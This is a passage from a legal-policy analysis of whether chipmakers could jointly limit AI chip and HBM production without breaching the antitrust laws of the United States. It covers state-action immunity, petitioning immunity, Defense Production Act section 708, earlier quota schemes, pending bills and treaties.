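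A business review letter would not stop customers from suing, either. A buyer of HBM could argue that three competitors had divided a market, which is normally unlawful per se, and a judge would not have to accept the department's reasoning about fisheries. Design B is therefore defensible but risky, and the government could remove most of the risk by setting the shares itself.

### What a single state could do

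One doctrine that protects producers acting under a government order arose from California's 1940 programme to support raisin prices. Growers could sell only about 30 per cent of their crop freely and had to deliver the rest to pools controlled by a committee, which held raisins back from the ordinary market. Growers proposed the programme, a state commission held hearings and approved it, and the growers then voted on it.

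Porter Brown, a raisin producer and packer, sued. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court assumed that the programme would have violated the Sherman Act if the growers had set it up by private contract. It upheld the programme anyway, because Congress had given no sign that it meant the Act to restrain a state acting as a sovereign. This ruling is the origin of state-action immunity. But the Court also said that a state cannot protect companies simply by authorising them to break the Act or declaring their conduct lawful.

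Later courts distinguished real state programmes from private cartels that a state had approved by using a two-part test from *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), a case about wine prices. As the U.S. Supreme Court restated the test in *324 Liquor*, the restraint must be a clearly expressed policy of the state, and the state must actively supervise it. In that case, New York met the first requirement because its legislature plainly wanted minimum liquor prices. It failed the second because no official set the wholesalers' prices, reviewed whether they were reasonable or monitored the market. Quoting *Midcal*, the Court called the arrangement "a gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price fixing.

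The Court tightened the test in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). North Carolina had given a board power to regulate dentistry, and practising dentists held most of its seats. When cheaper competitors began whitening teeth in shopping centres, the board sent them letters ordering them to stop. The board argued that, as a state agency, it needed no supervision. The Court held that it did, because active members of the profession controlled it. A state official with no stake in the market had to review the board's decisions and have the power to veto or change them.

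A state that wanted to cap chip output therefore could not leave the quotas to a board of chip executives without supervising it. Its legislature would have to express a clear policy of limiting output, and officials would have to examine the actual quotas. If the officials set every quota themselves, the companies could also rely on *Fisher* and might not need immunity.

A cap in Arizona, Texas or Oregon alone would achieve little, although they are the obvious candidates because TSMC, Samsung and Intel respectively have large plants there. California could influence the price of raisins because it grew nearly all of the country's crop, but most advanced logic chips come from Taiwan and most HBM from South Korea.

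Production would also move elsewhere. In the original imaginary market, demand is P = 100 − Q and three producers make 20 units each. If one state forced the producer on its territory down to 15, the other two, which are free to expand, would do best by making just under 22 each. The state's chip production would fall by a quarter, but world output would fall only from 60 units to about 58, or about 3 per cent, and the price would rise by less than 2.

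A state cap might also fail in court as interference with interstate commerce. Brown made that complaint against California and lost, partly because federal farm policy encouraged schemes of this kind. Federal policy today subsidises new chip plants, so a state that closed or restricted them would be working against federal policy.

State-action immunity does not cover a federal cap, because the doctrine rests on the states' status as sovereigns, and a federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it. A court would instead ask whether a statute exempted the companies from antitrust law or replaced that law for their industry.

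### Asking the government for a cap

Chipmakers may lobby together for a cap, even if their real motive is to raise prices. This is the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases. In *Noerr* (1961), railway companies ran a publicity campaign to turn the public and state governments against long-distance lorry companies, their main competitors. In *Pennington* (1965), large coal companies and a miners' union lobbied the Secretary of Labor for a minimum wage that smaller mines could not afford. The Court held that jointly asking a government to act does not violate the Sherman Act, however selfish the reason. A government needs to hear from the people its laws will affect, and most of them have selfish reasons for speaking.

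So the three HBM makers could jointly ask Congress for a limit of 45 units, pay for studies supporting it and testify in its favour. They could not agree to produce only 45 units while they waited for Congress to vote, or to withhold chips to pressure Congress into acting. The Supreme Court held that the doctrine did not protect the Washington lawyers who refused new cases until the city raised their fees. Their boycott itself restrained trade, whereas in the railways' case the restraint would have come from the law they asked for.

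The hardest case for the doctrine is an agreement that producers sign with a government. In the 1990s American states sued the four largest cigarette makers, which had 98 per cent of the market, over the cost of treating smokers. The companies first asked Congress for a national settlement that would have exempted them from antitrust law while they coordinated to achieve the settlement's goals. Congress rejected it in 1998, and later that year the companies settled with forty-six states without the exemption.

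Wholesalers complained that the settlement had created a cartel. A smaller manufacturer that joined it owed nothing if it kept to its past share of the market but had to pay if that share grew. Companies that stayed out had to pay into accounts controlled by the states. The rate was set to rise from about 27 cents a pack in 2001 to 36 cents by 2007. The wholesalers argued that these rules punished anyone who made more cigarettes than before and kept new companies out.

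In *A.D. Bedell Wholesale Company, Inc. v. Philip Morris Incorporated* (2001), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, denied the companies state-action immunity because, according to NAAG's summary, the states had a clear policy but did not actively supervise what the companies did under it. The companies still won, because the court regarded negotiating and signing the settlement as a form of petitioning the government. In *Mariana v. Fisher* (2003), the same court agreed that the settlement, as the plaintiffs described it, was an output cartel that violated the Sherman Act on its face, but held that the state officials involved were immune.

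The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, thought *Bedell* had stretched the doctrine too far by protecting what the companies did after they had finished petitioning. It urged the Supreme Court to take the case, but the Court declined. In 2012 another federal appeals court in Cincinnati rejected a small tobacco company's challenge to the settlement. That court relied on both *Noerr-Pennington* and state-action immunity, according to *Tobacco Firms in Master Settlement Agreement Were Immune from Competitor’s Antitrust Claims* (May, 2012).

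Chipmakers could cite these decisions if they negotiated a cap with federal officials and signed a contract instead of receiving an order, but relying on them would be risky. A court elsewhere could follow the Institute's view, and *Bedell* is hard to reconcile with *Socony-Vacuum*. If signing an agreement with officials were always enough, the oil companies in that case could have protected themselves by asking the Secretary of the Interior to sign theirs. The tobacco companies were also settling lawsuits, which gives a government a stronger reason to bargain than wanting fewer chips would.

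### What a valid cap leaves unlawful

Even under a quota system that Congress had approved, antitrust law would normally still apply to everything the quotas did not require. Some statutes include this rule expressly. When Congress created processing quotas for Bering Sea crab, it stated that nothing in the fisheries law waived the antitrust laws. The U.S. Code's *North Pacific fisheries conservation* (2019) also requires the Secretary of Commerce to collect the information the Justice Department and the FTC need to detect collusion among quota holders. A company that violates the antitrust laws can lose its crab quota. For a chipmaker, losing a production quota would probably be a worse punishment than a fine.

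**Prices and customers.** The companies still may not agree on prices, even though a binding cap largely determines the average price of a chip. *Socony-Vacuum* rules out the defense that such an agreement did no harm. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that a price that is reasonable today may be unreasonable tomorrow, and that nobody outside the group would be there to correct it. Agreeing on who sells to whom would be just as unlawful. Under a cap, Nvidia and Google can still bargain with three suppliers over price, delivery dates and quality. If SK Hynix agreed to leave Google to Samsung, and Samsung agreed to leave Nvidia to SK Hynix, both buyers would lose most of that bargaining power.

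**Cutting below the cap together.** A cap sets a maximum, so it does not excuse an agreement to produce less. Suppose demand is again P = 140 − Q, and the government gives each of the three producers a quota of 25. They make 75 units, the price is 65, and each earns 1,125. A producer that cut to 20 on its own would earn only 1,000. If all three cut to 20, the price would rise to 80 and each would earn 1,200. The cut is profitable only if all three make it, so they have a reason to agree on it. Buyers would pay an extra 15 on each of 60 units, an overcharge of 900, and could sue for three times that, or 2,700.

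**Trading quotas on side terms.** Letting producers trade quotas can lower the cost of making the same number of chips. If Samsung can make a chip for 15 and Micron for 20, moving one unit of quota from Micron to Samsung saves 5. The United States has long let power companies trade allowances to emit sulphur dioxide in this way. The U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units* leaves the antitrust laws fully applicable to the transfer, use or sale of these allowances. A transfer takes effect only when both sides have certified it in writing and the regulator has recorded it.

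Recording a quota transfer may not reveal the promises that go with it. Micron might sell quota to Samsung cheaply if Samsung promised not to compete for one of Micron's customers. Micron might also accept payment to leave part of its quota unused, which would be an agreement to cut output below the cap. A regulator could make both companies swear that they had disclosed every term, so that a hidden promise would be a false statement as well as a possible antitrust violation. It could also run an exchange on which sellers would not know who was buying.

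A company could also abuse a quota on its own. Under the crab law, some fishermen hold shares that let them sell their catch to any processor, and a processor that uses its own quota as leverage to acquire those shares forfeits the quota. An HBM maker might similarly refuse to sell scarce HBM to customers unless they also bought its ordinary memory. Whether that broke the general antitrust laws would depend on the company's market power and the effect on competitors, so a chip statute should forbid it directly.

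**Sharing production data.** Competitors can violate Section 1 by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), companies that made about 90 per cent of the cardboard boxes sold in the south-eastern United States told each other, on request, the latest prices they had charged or quoted to particular customers. None of them promised to match the others' prices, but the Supreme Court still found a violation because a few sellers dominated the market, the companies' boxes were much alike, and the exchange tended to keep prices from falling.

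The Court was more cautious in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), which involved plasterboard makers who telephoned each other to check prices they had offered. It held that exchanging information is not unlawful per se and can sometimes make a market more competitive. Judges should consider the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged, with current prices the most likely to harm competition. The Court also held that prosecutors in a criminal antitrust case must prove intent. This gives some protection to companies that exchange data in good faith for a regulator's purposes, but buyers suing for damages do not have to prove intent.

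HBM has most of the features that worried the Court in *Container*. Only three companies sell it, buyers have few alternatives, and the companies would exchange figures on output, which determines the price under a cap. A regulator needs to know how many wafers each company started, how many working chips it got from them and how many it has in stock, but the companies don't need to know this about each other.

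If a regulator published only the producers' combined output, each company could subtract its own output to find its rivals' total. Suppose three producers each had a quota of 20 units and together made 57 in a quarter. A company that had made 20 would know that its two rivals had made 37, which is 3 short of their combined quota. The companies could use such figures to check whether a secret agreement to underproduce was holding, as the DRAM cartel did with its members' sales figures. Delaying publication by a year would make the figures much less useful for this.

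The quotas are harder to keep secret. Publishing them would help the companies answer a claim of collusion, but each company would also know the most its rivals could produce. A regulator could still reasonably publish the quotas while keeping actual output, stocks and customers' orders confidential. If the companies had to settle a shared technical question, such as whether a defective chip counts towards a quota, they could each put it to the regulator separately or discuss it at a meeting that an official chaired and minuted.

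## What an act of Congress would have to say

Congress can protect chipmakers that limit their output, most safely by writing the protection into the statute that creates the cap. Otherwise, judges would have to decide whether the cap and the Sherman Act could operate together, and they rarely conclude that Congress repealed part of the Sherman Act without saying so. The closest existing protection is section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which covers some agreements between competitors that the President has approved. But Congress wrote that section to help industry increase production, so it is a doubtful basis for limiting output.

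### Express exemptions and implied repeal

An express exemption can be very short. *15 U.S.C. § 640* covers acts that the President requests under an approved small-business agreement and finds to be in the public interest as contributing to national defense. It provides that no such act "shall be construed to be within the prohibitions of the antitrust laws". A company relying on this exemption has to prove the approval, the request and the finding, but it doesn't have to persuade a judge that Congress meant to protect it.

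Implied repeal is a court's finding that a later federal regulatory scheme displaces antitrust law even though Congress did not expressly exempt the conduct. Courts require "clear repugnancy" between the two, meaning that applying antitrust law would defeat the scheme. Even then, they displace antitrust law only as far as necessary to make the scheme work.

The New York Stock Exchange had long fixed its brokers' commissions, and an investor sued. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled for the exchange because Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) power to review and change the rates, and the SEC had used that power for years. If the Sherman Act had made every fixed rate illegal, the SEC would have had no fixed rates to review. The SEC had just abolished fixed commissions, which helped to show that the regulator controlled the rates.

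The Court went further in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007). Investors accused ten investment banks of conspiring over popular share offerings, for example by making buyers promise to buy more shares later at higher prices. The SEC also prohibited much of this conduct, so the two sets of rules did not obviously conflict. But lawful and unlawful selling were hard to tell apart, and the Court feared that juries would draw the line differently from the SEC and deter banks from conduct that the SEC wanted to allow. It considered whether a regulator had power over the conduct and used that power, whether the two laws could produce conflicting standards, and whether the conduct was central to what securities law regulates.

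If a law let the Department of Commerce set chip quotas and a buyer sued over the quotas themselves, the case for implied repeal would be strong on all four points. It would be weak if the buyer sued over a meeting about prices, because the department would have no power over prices and a ban on such meetings would not interfere with the quotas. Implied repeal would therefore add only a little to the protection that *Fisher v. Berkeley* already gives a company that obeys a limit imposed by the government alone.

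Congress can also rule out implied repeal, perhaps without meaning to. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local telephone companies to share their networks with competitors. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that such detailed regulation would have been "a good candidate" for implied immunity, but Verizon had none because Congress had written in the Act that nothing in it should "modify, impair, or supersede" the antitrust laws. Verizon still won, because the Sherman Act did not require it to give rivals the help the plaintiff wanted. Chipmakers that had agreed to limit output could not expect to win on that ground.

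Many statutes, including the crab-quota and sulphur dioxide laws, contain a clause preserving antitrust law. If Congress copied such a clause into a cap statute without an exception for obeying the quotas, the clause could remove the immunity that a court might otherwise infer.

### Section 708, step by step

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the President put defence orders ahead of others, subsidise the production of critical goods, and approve voluntary agreements within an industry. Section 708 governs those agreements. The FTC describes it as a limited antitrust exemption and gives the example of companies promising ships to the Department of Defense for emergencies.

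To have SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron agree on a limit for HBM under this section, the President must first find that there may be a "direct threat to the national defense" or to the programmes that prepare for it, according to the U.S. Code. The President may then delegate the work to a Senate-confirmed official, such as the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching the companies, and needs the Attorney General's permission to approach them. The Secretary must also issue rules for developing such agreements, with the Attorney General's approval.

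The companies would develop the agreement at meetings chaired by the Secretary or a delegate, with representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC present. The government must announce each meeting a week in advance and keep a verbatim transcript. Outsiders may submit written views and may attend, unless the subject is exempt, as classified information and trade secrets are. Nvidia could therefore object before the companies had agreed on anything.

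Before the agreement takes effect, the Secretary must certify in writing that it is necessary for the national defense and send Congress a copy. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, must also find in writing that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve the same purpose, and that the purpose could not reasonably be achieved without an agreement. That last finding would be hard to make for a chip cap if officials already had the power to order each company to produce less.

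After approval, a federal employee must attend every meeting held to carry out the agreement, and the companies must keep records and open them to inspection. The Secretary or the Attorney General can change or end the agreement at any time, and the companies have no protection for anything they do under it afterwards. The agreement expires after five years unless both officials repeat their findings.

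In return, participants get a defence to civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and "any similar law of any State", a phrase that would cover most claims by indirect purchasers. A company using the defence must prove that it followed the statute, the rules and the terms of the agreement, and that the government actively supervised the agreement. It must also prove that its actions were within the agreement's scope, except for steps it took while the agreement was being developed. The defence fails if the other side proves that the company acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws". An obvious example of such proof would be an email between two HBM makers about using the approved limit to hide a price agreement.

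Section 708 also gives companies a defence to breach-of-contract claims if the breach resulted mainly from steps they took in an emergency to carry out the agreement. They must still limit the customer's losses as far as they can. The defence could matter a great deal to HBM makers, which have signed long-term supply contracts.

Section 707 probably would not help against an antitrust claim. It protects anyone who obeys an order under the Act from damages and penalties, even if a court later finds the order invalid, but section 708 provides that nothing else in the Act creates a defence under the antitrust laws.

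### Recent use, and whether the Act is in force

In March 2020 President Trump delegated the section 708 power to the Secretaries of Health and Human Services and Homeland Security for the response to COVID-19. That August the Federal Emergency Management Agency put into effect a five-year agreement under which companies could coordinate the manufacture and distribution of medical supplies such as protective equipment. In a memorandum on munitions dated 11 June 2026, Trump made a finding in the words section 708 requires, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

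Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary, and Congress has recently renewed it for only months at a time. Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that it lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026 and, in December 2025, to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to 11 December 2026 as part of a stopgap spending bill, which *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (GovCon Wire) reported became law in early September. The Act is therefore in force in early December 2026 but due to expire within days. Trump used it in October to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026).

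Congress has exempted sections 707 and 708 of the Defense Production Act from the act's expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The government could therefore still approve voluntary agreements on 12 December even if Congress did nothing.

### Could a power to expand supply support a limit?

Until 2009, section 708 agreements had to contribute to defence through preparedness programmes and "the expansion of productive capacity and supply". Congress then required only that they "help provide for the national defense". The chipmakers' lawyers could argue that an agreement no longer has to expand capacity or supply. The Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, so they could add that fewer AI chips would mean fewer AI-assisted attacks on power stations and hospitals.

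The argument is reasonable but risky. Section 708's heading still refers to expanding production capacity and supply, and so do the rules for making these agreements, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (1981). The pandemic agreement and the shipping example both concern getting more of something to where it is needed. The Supreme Court has also become suspicious of agencies that claim broad new powers under old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic significance, and a limit on AI chips would surely be one.

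The companies would bear much of the risk. If a court decided years later that section 708 did not cover limits on output, they might lose their defence and owe treble damages for all the output they had withheld in the meantime.

Another part of the Act lets the President allocate materials, including in the civilian market. During the Korean War, officials used this power to ration steel, copper and aluminium among manufacturers, which restricted how many cars and appliances they could make. To control civilian distribution today, the President must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Such a finding could justify reserving AI chips for the military at the expense of commercial data centres. A cap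 on chip output seems much harder to justify this way, since it would worsen the scarcity that the President had to find.

### American laws that have limited output

Congress has allowed limits on output or sales before. Federal officials chose the quantity in some cases, state officials in others, and the sellers themselves in still others.

The Agricultural Marketing Agreement Act of 1937 lets the Secretary of Agriculture issue marketing orders, which can limit how much of a crop reaches the market. Committees of growers and handlers (the companies that pack and sell the crop) usually recommend the limits and the Secretary sets them, but growers normally have to approve the order itself in a vote. Congress expressly exempted marketing agreements between the Secretary and handlers from antitrust law, but not private deals in the same industry. When prosecutors accused Chicago milk distributors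 of fixing prices, the distributors argued that the 1937 Act had put milk under the Secretary's control instead of antitrust law. The Supreme Court disagreed in *United States v. Borden* (1939), because the Secretary's power to regulate milk did not protect an arrangement that the Secretary had never adopted.

The form of a limit also matters. A federal marketing order for raisins required growers in one season to set aside 47 per cent of their crop for the government. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken the growers' property and owed them compensation. It distinguished this from a limit on production, even though the cost to a grower might be the same. A chip cap would therefore be safer if it limited production than if the government seized surplus chips after companies made them.

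The oil-quota system divided the work between the states and the federal government. State agencies, chiefly the Texas Railroad Commission, set monthly production limits using federal forecasts of demand and the amounts refiners said they wanted to buy. Producers who exceeded their limits could undercut others by selling in other states, which a single state could not easily stop. The Connally Hot Oil Act of 1935 made it a federal offence to ship the excess oil across state lines. The companies still could not legally agree on prices or buying, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Socony-Vacuum*. With Congress's consent, the oil states also signed a compact whose stated purpose was to prevent waste and not to fix prices.

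The same arrangement could help with chips. If South Korea set quotas for SK Hynix and Samsung, Congress could ban imports of HBM made above those quotas, as it banned shipments of excess oil. The United States would then support another government's limit without choosing the figure itself.

The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 gives sellers the most freedom. It lets American companies form export associations, which may set export prices and divide foreign orders among their members. The companies choose the quantities and only have to register with the FTC. But an association may not restrain trade within the United States, harm American exporters outside the association, or deliberately raise or lower American prices. A federal court held in a 1949 case about alkali that the act's antitrust exemption did not cover agreements with foreign producers to divide the world market.

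Webb-Pomerene could not support an AI chip cap. It covers only exports from the United States, so it would not cover HBM made in South Korea. A cap on total output would also raise prices for American buyers. Even a limit on exports alone might not qualify, since the companies might sell the surplus at home and push American prices down.

Congress has also let oil companies obtain antitrust immunity for voluntary agreements that carry out an international emergency response, but only if they follow the procedures in the U.S. Code's *International voluntary agreements*. The Secretary of Energy must consult the FTC and the Secretary of State about those procedures, then get the Attorney General's approval. Because the statute makes these the sole procedures, the companies cannot argue that a less formal approval was enough.

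### How much Congress can leave to the industry

The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* had hoped for protection under the National Industrial Recovery Act, whose industry codes sometimes restricted output. The cotton textile code, for instance, limited how many hours a week mills could run their machines. The Supreme Court struck down the code system in *Schechter Poultry v. United States* (1935). Congress had given the President almost no guidance on which codes to approve, and the Court found that letting trade associations make the law was "utterly inconsistent" with Congress's duties.

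The statute in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) let some coal companies regulate their competitors. If companies producing more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with unions representing more than half the miners, the agreement bound every other producer. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the companies' interests were opposed to those of the competitors they regulated.

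Under a similar rule for HBM, SK Hynix and Samsung could set Micron's quota, since together they hold 83 per cent of the market, and they would have an incentive to make it small. Carter Coal is a serious obstacle to any version of design B in which a majority can bind a producer that disagrees. It is less of a problem if the quota agreement binds only the companies that sign it, but then the government could not limit a company that refused.

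Congress replaced the coal law with one that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could accept, reject or change. The Court upheld that version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). It reached a similar result in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies. A private company helped calculate those charges, but the Court found that the company only advised the regulator. HBM makers could therefore propose quotas, as long as officials had the power and the staff to set different ones.

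*Schechter* and *Carter Coal* also relied on a narrow view of Congress's commerce power that the Court soon abandoned. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), it upheld a federal wheat quota against a farmer who had planted 23 acres instead of the permitted 11 and used much of the crop on the farm. Congress could therefore limit chip production inside the United States, but it would still have to tell officials what the limit was for. A statute might allow enough new chips to replace worn-out ones and supply approved uses, which is roughly how Scher and colleagues describe the limits in their draft treaty.

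### Proposals in Congress

Several members of Congress have proposed an antitrust exemption for AI safety, but none of the main proposals mentions chip production. On 18 June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, offered the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) for the House version of the annual defence bill. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, filed a very similar amendment to the Senate version on 13 July. The Congressional Record lists it as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning that the Senate could take it up later. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year.

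Schiff and Banks introduced a separate bill on 23 July, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* lists it as referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Latta and eight colleagues introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) the same day, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee. As of early December, the press had not reported any such exemption becoming law.

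The sponsors present the bill mainly as a defence against theft. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026) cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Senator Banks's office (2026) calls the measure a "narrowly tailored" safe harbour.

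The two amendments to the defence bill would let companies share information about dangers such as AI-assisted weapons or the loss of human control over an AI system. Companies could also coordinate ways of reducing those dangers by limiting the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation of artificial intelligence". They would have to give prior written notice to the Attorney General and, under Latta's version, the FTC, but they would not need approval. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and exclusively for the permitted purpose, allowing for an insubstantial amount of other use.

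An HBM maker could argue that limiting memory limits the training of AI, but that reading would be strained, because the list covers what companies do with AI systems and omits making the hardware. The amendments also protect exchanging information and assistance to coordinate a limit, but do not expressly protect carrying it out. A court would probably infer that protection for an AI developer, since the required notice must describe the "proposed coordinated delay or limitation". It would have less reason to do so for a chipmaker.

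Another weakness is that both amendments expressly exclude price fixing, dividing markets and boycotts from the right to share information, but not from the right to coordinate limits, where companies would be more tempted to do these things. Latta's version partly makes up for this by letting the Attorney General or the FTC seek an injunction against companies that act in bad faith or are unreasonably anticompetitive.

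The Defense Production Act is also up for revision. The DPA Modernization Act would renew it until September 2031 and let the President put government orders first only in declared emergencies and disasters. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service. In June, Representative Warren Davidson proposed adding it to the defence bill through the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

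Three leading chip bills, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would restrict China's access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, but would not cap total production. In July, an article posted by Senator Banks's office cited multiple sources who expected all three to go into the Senate's defence bill.

### The clauses of a cap statute

A statute for design C, in which officials set each producer's quota, would need at least eight provisions. The wording in the table is only illustrative.

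| Provision | What the statute might say |
|---|---|
| Named authority | The Secretary of Commerce may limit yearly production of listed AI chips and HBM to what replacements and approved uses require |
| Quotas set by officials | The Secretary sets each producer's quota by a published method; producers may comment but may not agree on shares |
| Supervision | Officials check each producer's output every quarter, may revise any quota, and attend any joint meeting |
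| Immunity for compliance | Nobody is liable under antitrust law for keeping within a quota, even if a court later strikes the quota down |
| State law | The same immunity applies to state antitrust and consumer protection laws |
| Private suits | The immunity covers damages and injunctions as well as prosecution |
| Exclusions | Antitrust law still applies to agreements on prices, customers, output below the quotas, or side terms in quota trades |
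| Expiry date | The power ends after five years unless Congress renews it; companies stay protected for what they did before then |

The act should say whether it overrides state antitrust law. In *California v. ARC America* (1989), the Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law does not override state laws that let indirect purchasers recover damages. Suppose demand is P = 140 − Q and a cap cuts output from 90 units to 60, raising the price from 50 to 80. Buyers pay an extra 30 on each of 60 units, or 1,800. A state law that tripled damages would make the producers liable for 5,400, while their entire profit would be 3,600. A company could argue that state law cannot punish it for obeying a binding federal limit, and it would probably win. The argument would be weaker if the federal law only permitted the limit, as section 708 does.

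Congress could protect companies only partly from private suits. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a joint research or production venture owe only actual damages, rather than triple, if a court later finds that the venture broke antitrust law. That might suit companies cooperating on chip security, but it would be unfair to a company under a compulsory quota, which could not avoid the damages by leaving the scheme. Such a company would also need a defence to contract claims. If Micron had promised Google more HBM than its quota allowed, antitrust immunity would not stop Google from suing over the missing chips.

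The act's immunity and exclusions have to be consistent. A clause preserving antitrust law "except for acts that a quota requires" would avoid the problem in *Trinko* while leaving the industry's other conduct open to challenge. Congress should also decide who keeps the extra profit from the quotas. The original Defense Production Act included a power to set price ceilings, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. Auctioning the quotas would be one way to recover some of the profit without having officials set prices.

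An expiry date would force Congress to check whether the cap still served its purpose, but the recent history of the Defense Production Act shows the danger of very short renewals. Producers plan factories years ahead and could not sensibly rely on a law that might lapse in ten weeks. HBM also takes months to make, so the statute should specify whether a quota covers chips started before the law expires and finished afterwards.

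## What a treaty or executive agreement can authorise

A treaty could oblige the United States to limit AI chip production without protecting chipmakers from antitrust claims. The President can ratify a treaty once two-thirds of the Senate have approved it, but a treaty that regulates an industry usually changes American law only when Congress passes a statute to carry it out. An executive agreement, which the President makes with another government without a Senate vote, is weaker still. When American officials wanted foreign companies to sell less or charge more, they often asked for restraint instead of using a treaty or statute, as they did with steel in 1968, Japanese cars in 1981 and Japanese memory chips in 1986. The companies that complied faced very different legal risks.

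### When a treaty binds American courts

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to carry out a ruling of the International Court of Justice, even though President George W. Bush had directed state courts to do so. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder without telling him that he could ask Mexico's consulate for help, a right under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations. In 2004 the international court ruled that the United States had violated the convention in the cases of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, and owed each of them a review of the conviction and sentence.

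The United States had promised in the United Nations Charter to comply with decisions of the International Court of Justice. The Supreme Court read this as a commitment by the President and Congress to act later, not as a rule for judges to apply. A treaty binds American courts only if Congress has passed a law implementing it, or if its text conveys that it is "self-executing", meaning that it takes effect directly, and the Senate approved it on that basis.

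The production limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would probably meet the same obstacle. If the treaty's Executive Council set a limit of 60 units, the United States would have an obligation to the other members to comply. But American courts could not enforce that limit against Micron, and the limit alone would not give Micron a defence against a customer's antitrust claim.

The drafters could try to avoid this by including a clause that courts can apply directly, under which no producer is liable for keeping within its quota. A self-executing treaty ranks equally with a federal statute, and the later one prevails if they conflict, so such a clause could override both the Sherman Act and state antitrust laws. However, judges would want very clear wording, and the Senate often approves a treaty only on the understanding that it is not self-executing. Lawyers also generally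 accept that a treaty cannot create a federal crime by itself, so the government would need a statute anyway if it wanted to prosecute producers that exceeded their quotas.

An executive agreement has less force than a treaty. In *Medellín*, the Court relied on Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 scheme, in which the President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. Bush's order to the state courts fell into the weakest category, because when a treaty needs a statute to take effect, it is for Congress to pass one. A presidential promise that chipmakers could jointly limit output would fall into the same category, because the Sherman Act forbids them to do so.

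The Supreme Court has let some executive agreements override existing legal rights, but mainly agreements that settle claims between Americans and foreign governments or citizens. Presidents had made such agreements for generations with Congress's knowledge, and in *Medellín* the Court limited the exception to them. There is no comparable tradition of excusing companies from antitrust law. In 1953 a federal appeals court held that an executive agreement limiting Canadian exports was void because Congress had not authorised it and had prescribed a different procedure. The Supreme Court later refused to rule on that point, as the D.C. Circuit noted in a 1974 case about steel, *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. Henry A. Kissinger*.

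### Steelmakers that limited their own exports

American steel imports grew more than tenfold between 1958 and 1968, and members of Congress proposed compulsory quotas. The State Department feared that quotas would provoke retaliation under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on world trade. It also thought that negotiating official limits would cause other governments political trouble at home, so it went to the producers instead. After six months of talks, the Japanese and European steel associations wrote to the Secretary of State in December 1968, giving the maximum tonnages they intended to ship in each of the next three years. In 1972 they extended the limits to the end of 1974. By then the arrangement affected 85 per cent of American steel imports. It was very close to design A, in which producers agree on limits at a government's urging.

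Consumers Union, an American consumer organisation, sued the officials and the steelmakers. It first alleged a Sherman Act violation but permanently dropped that claim, leaving only the argument that the officials had exceeded their powers. In *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Rogers* (1973), Judge Gesell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia still declared that the arrangement was not exempt from antitrust law, because the President "clearly has no authority to give binding assurances" that conduct is lawful under the Act. The government cited *Parker v. Brown*, the raisin case, but Gesell answered that a legislature had created the restraint in *Parker*, whereas here the executive was trying to make its own exception. He added that an outright agreement among foreign producers to limit a substantial amount of sales to the United States violates the Act. He thought a court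 might well have inferred immunity if the government had used the procedure in Congress's trade legislation.

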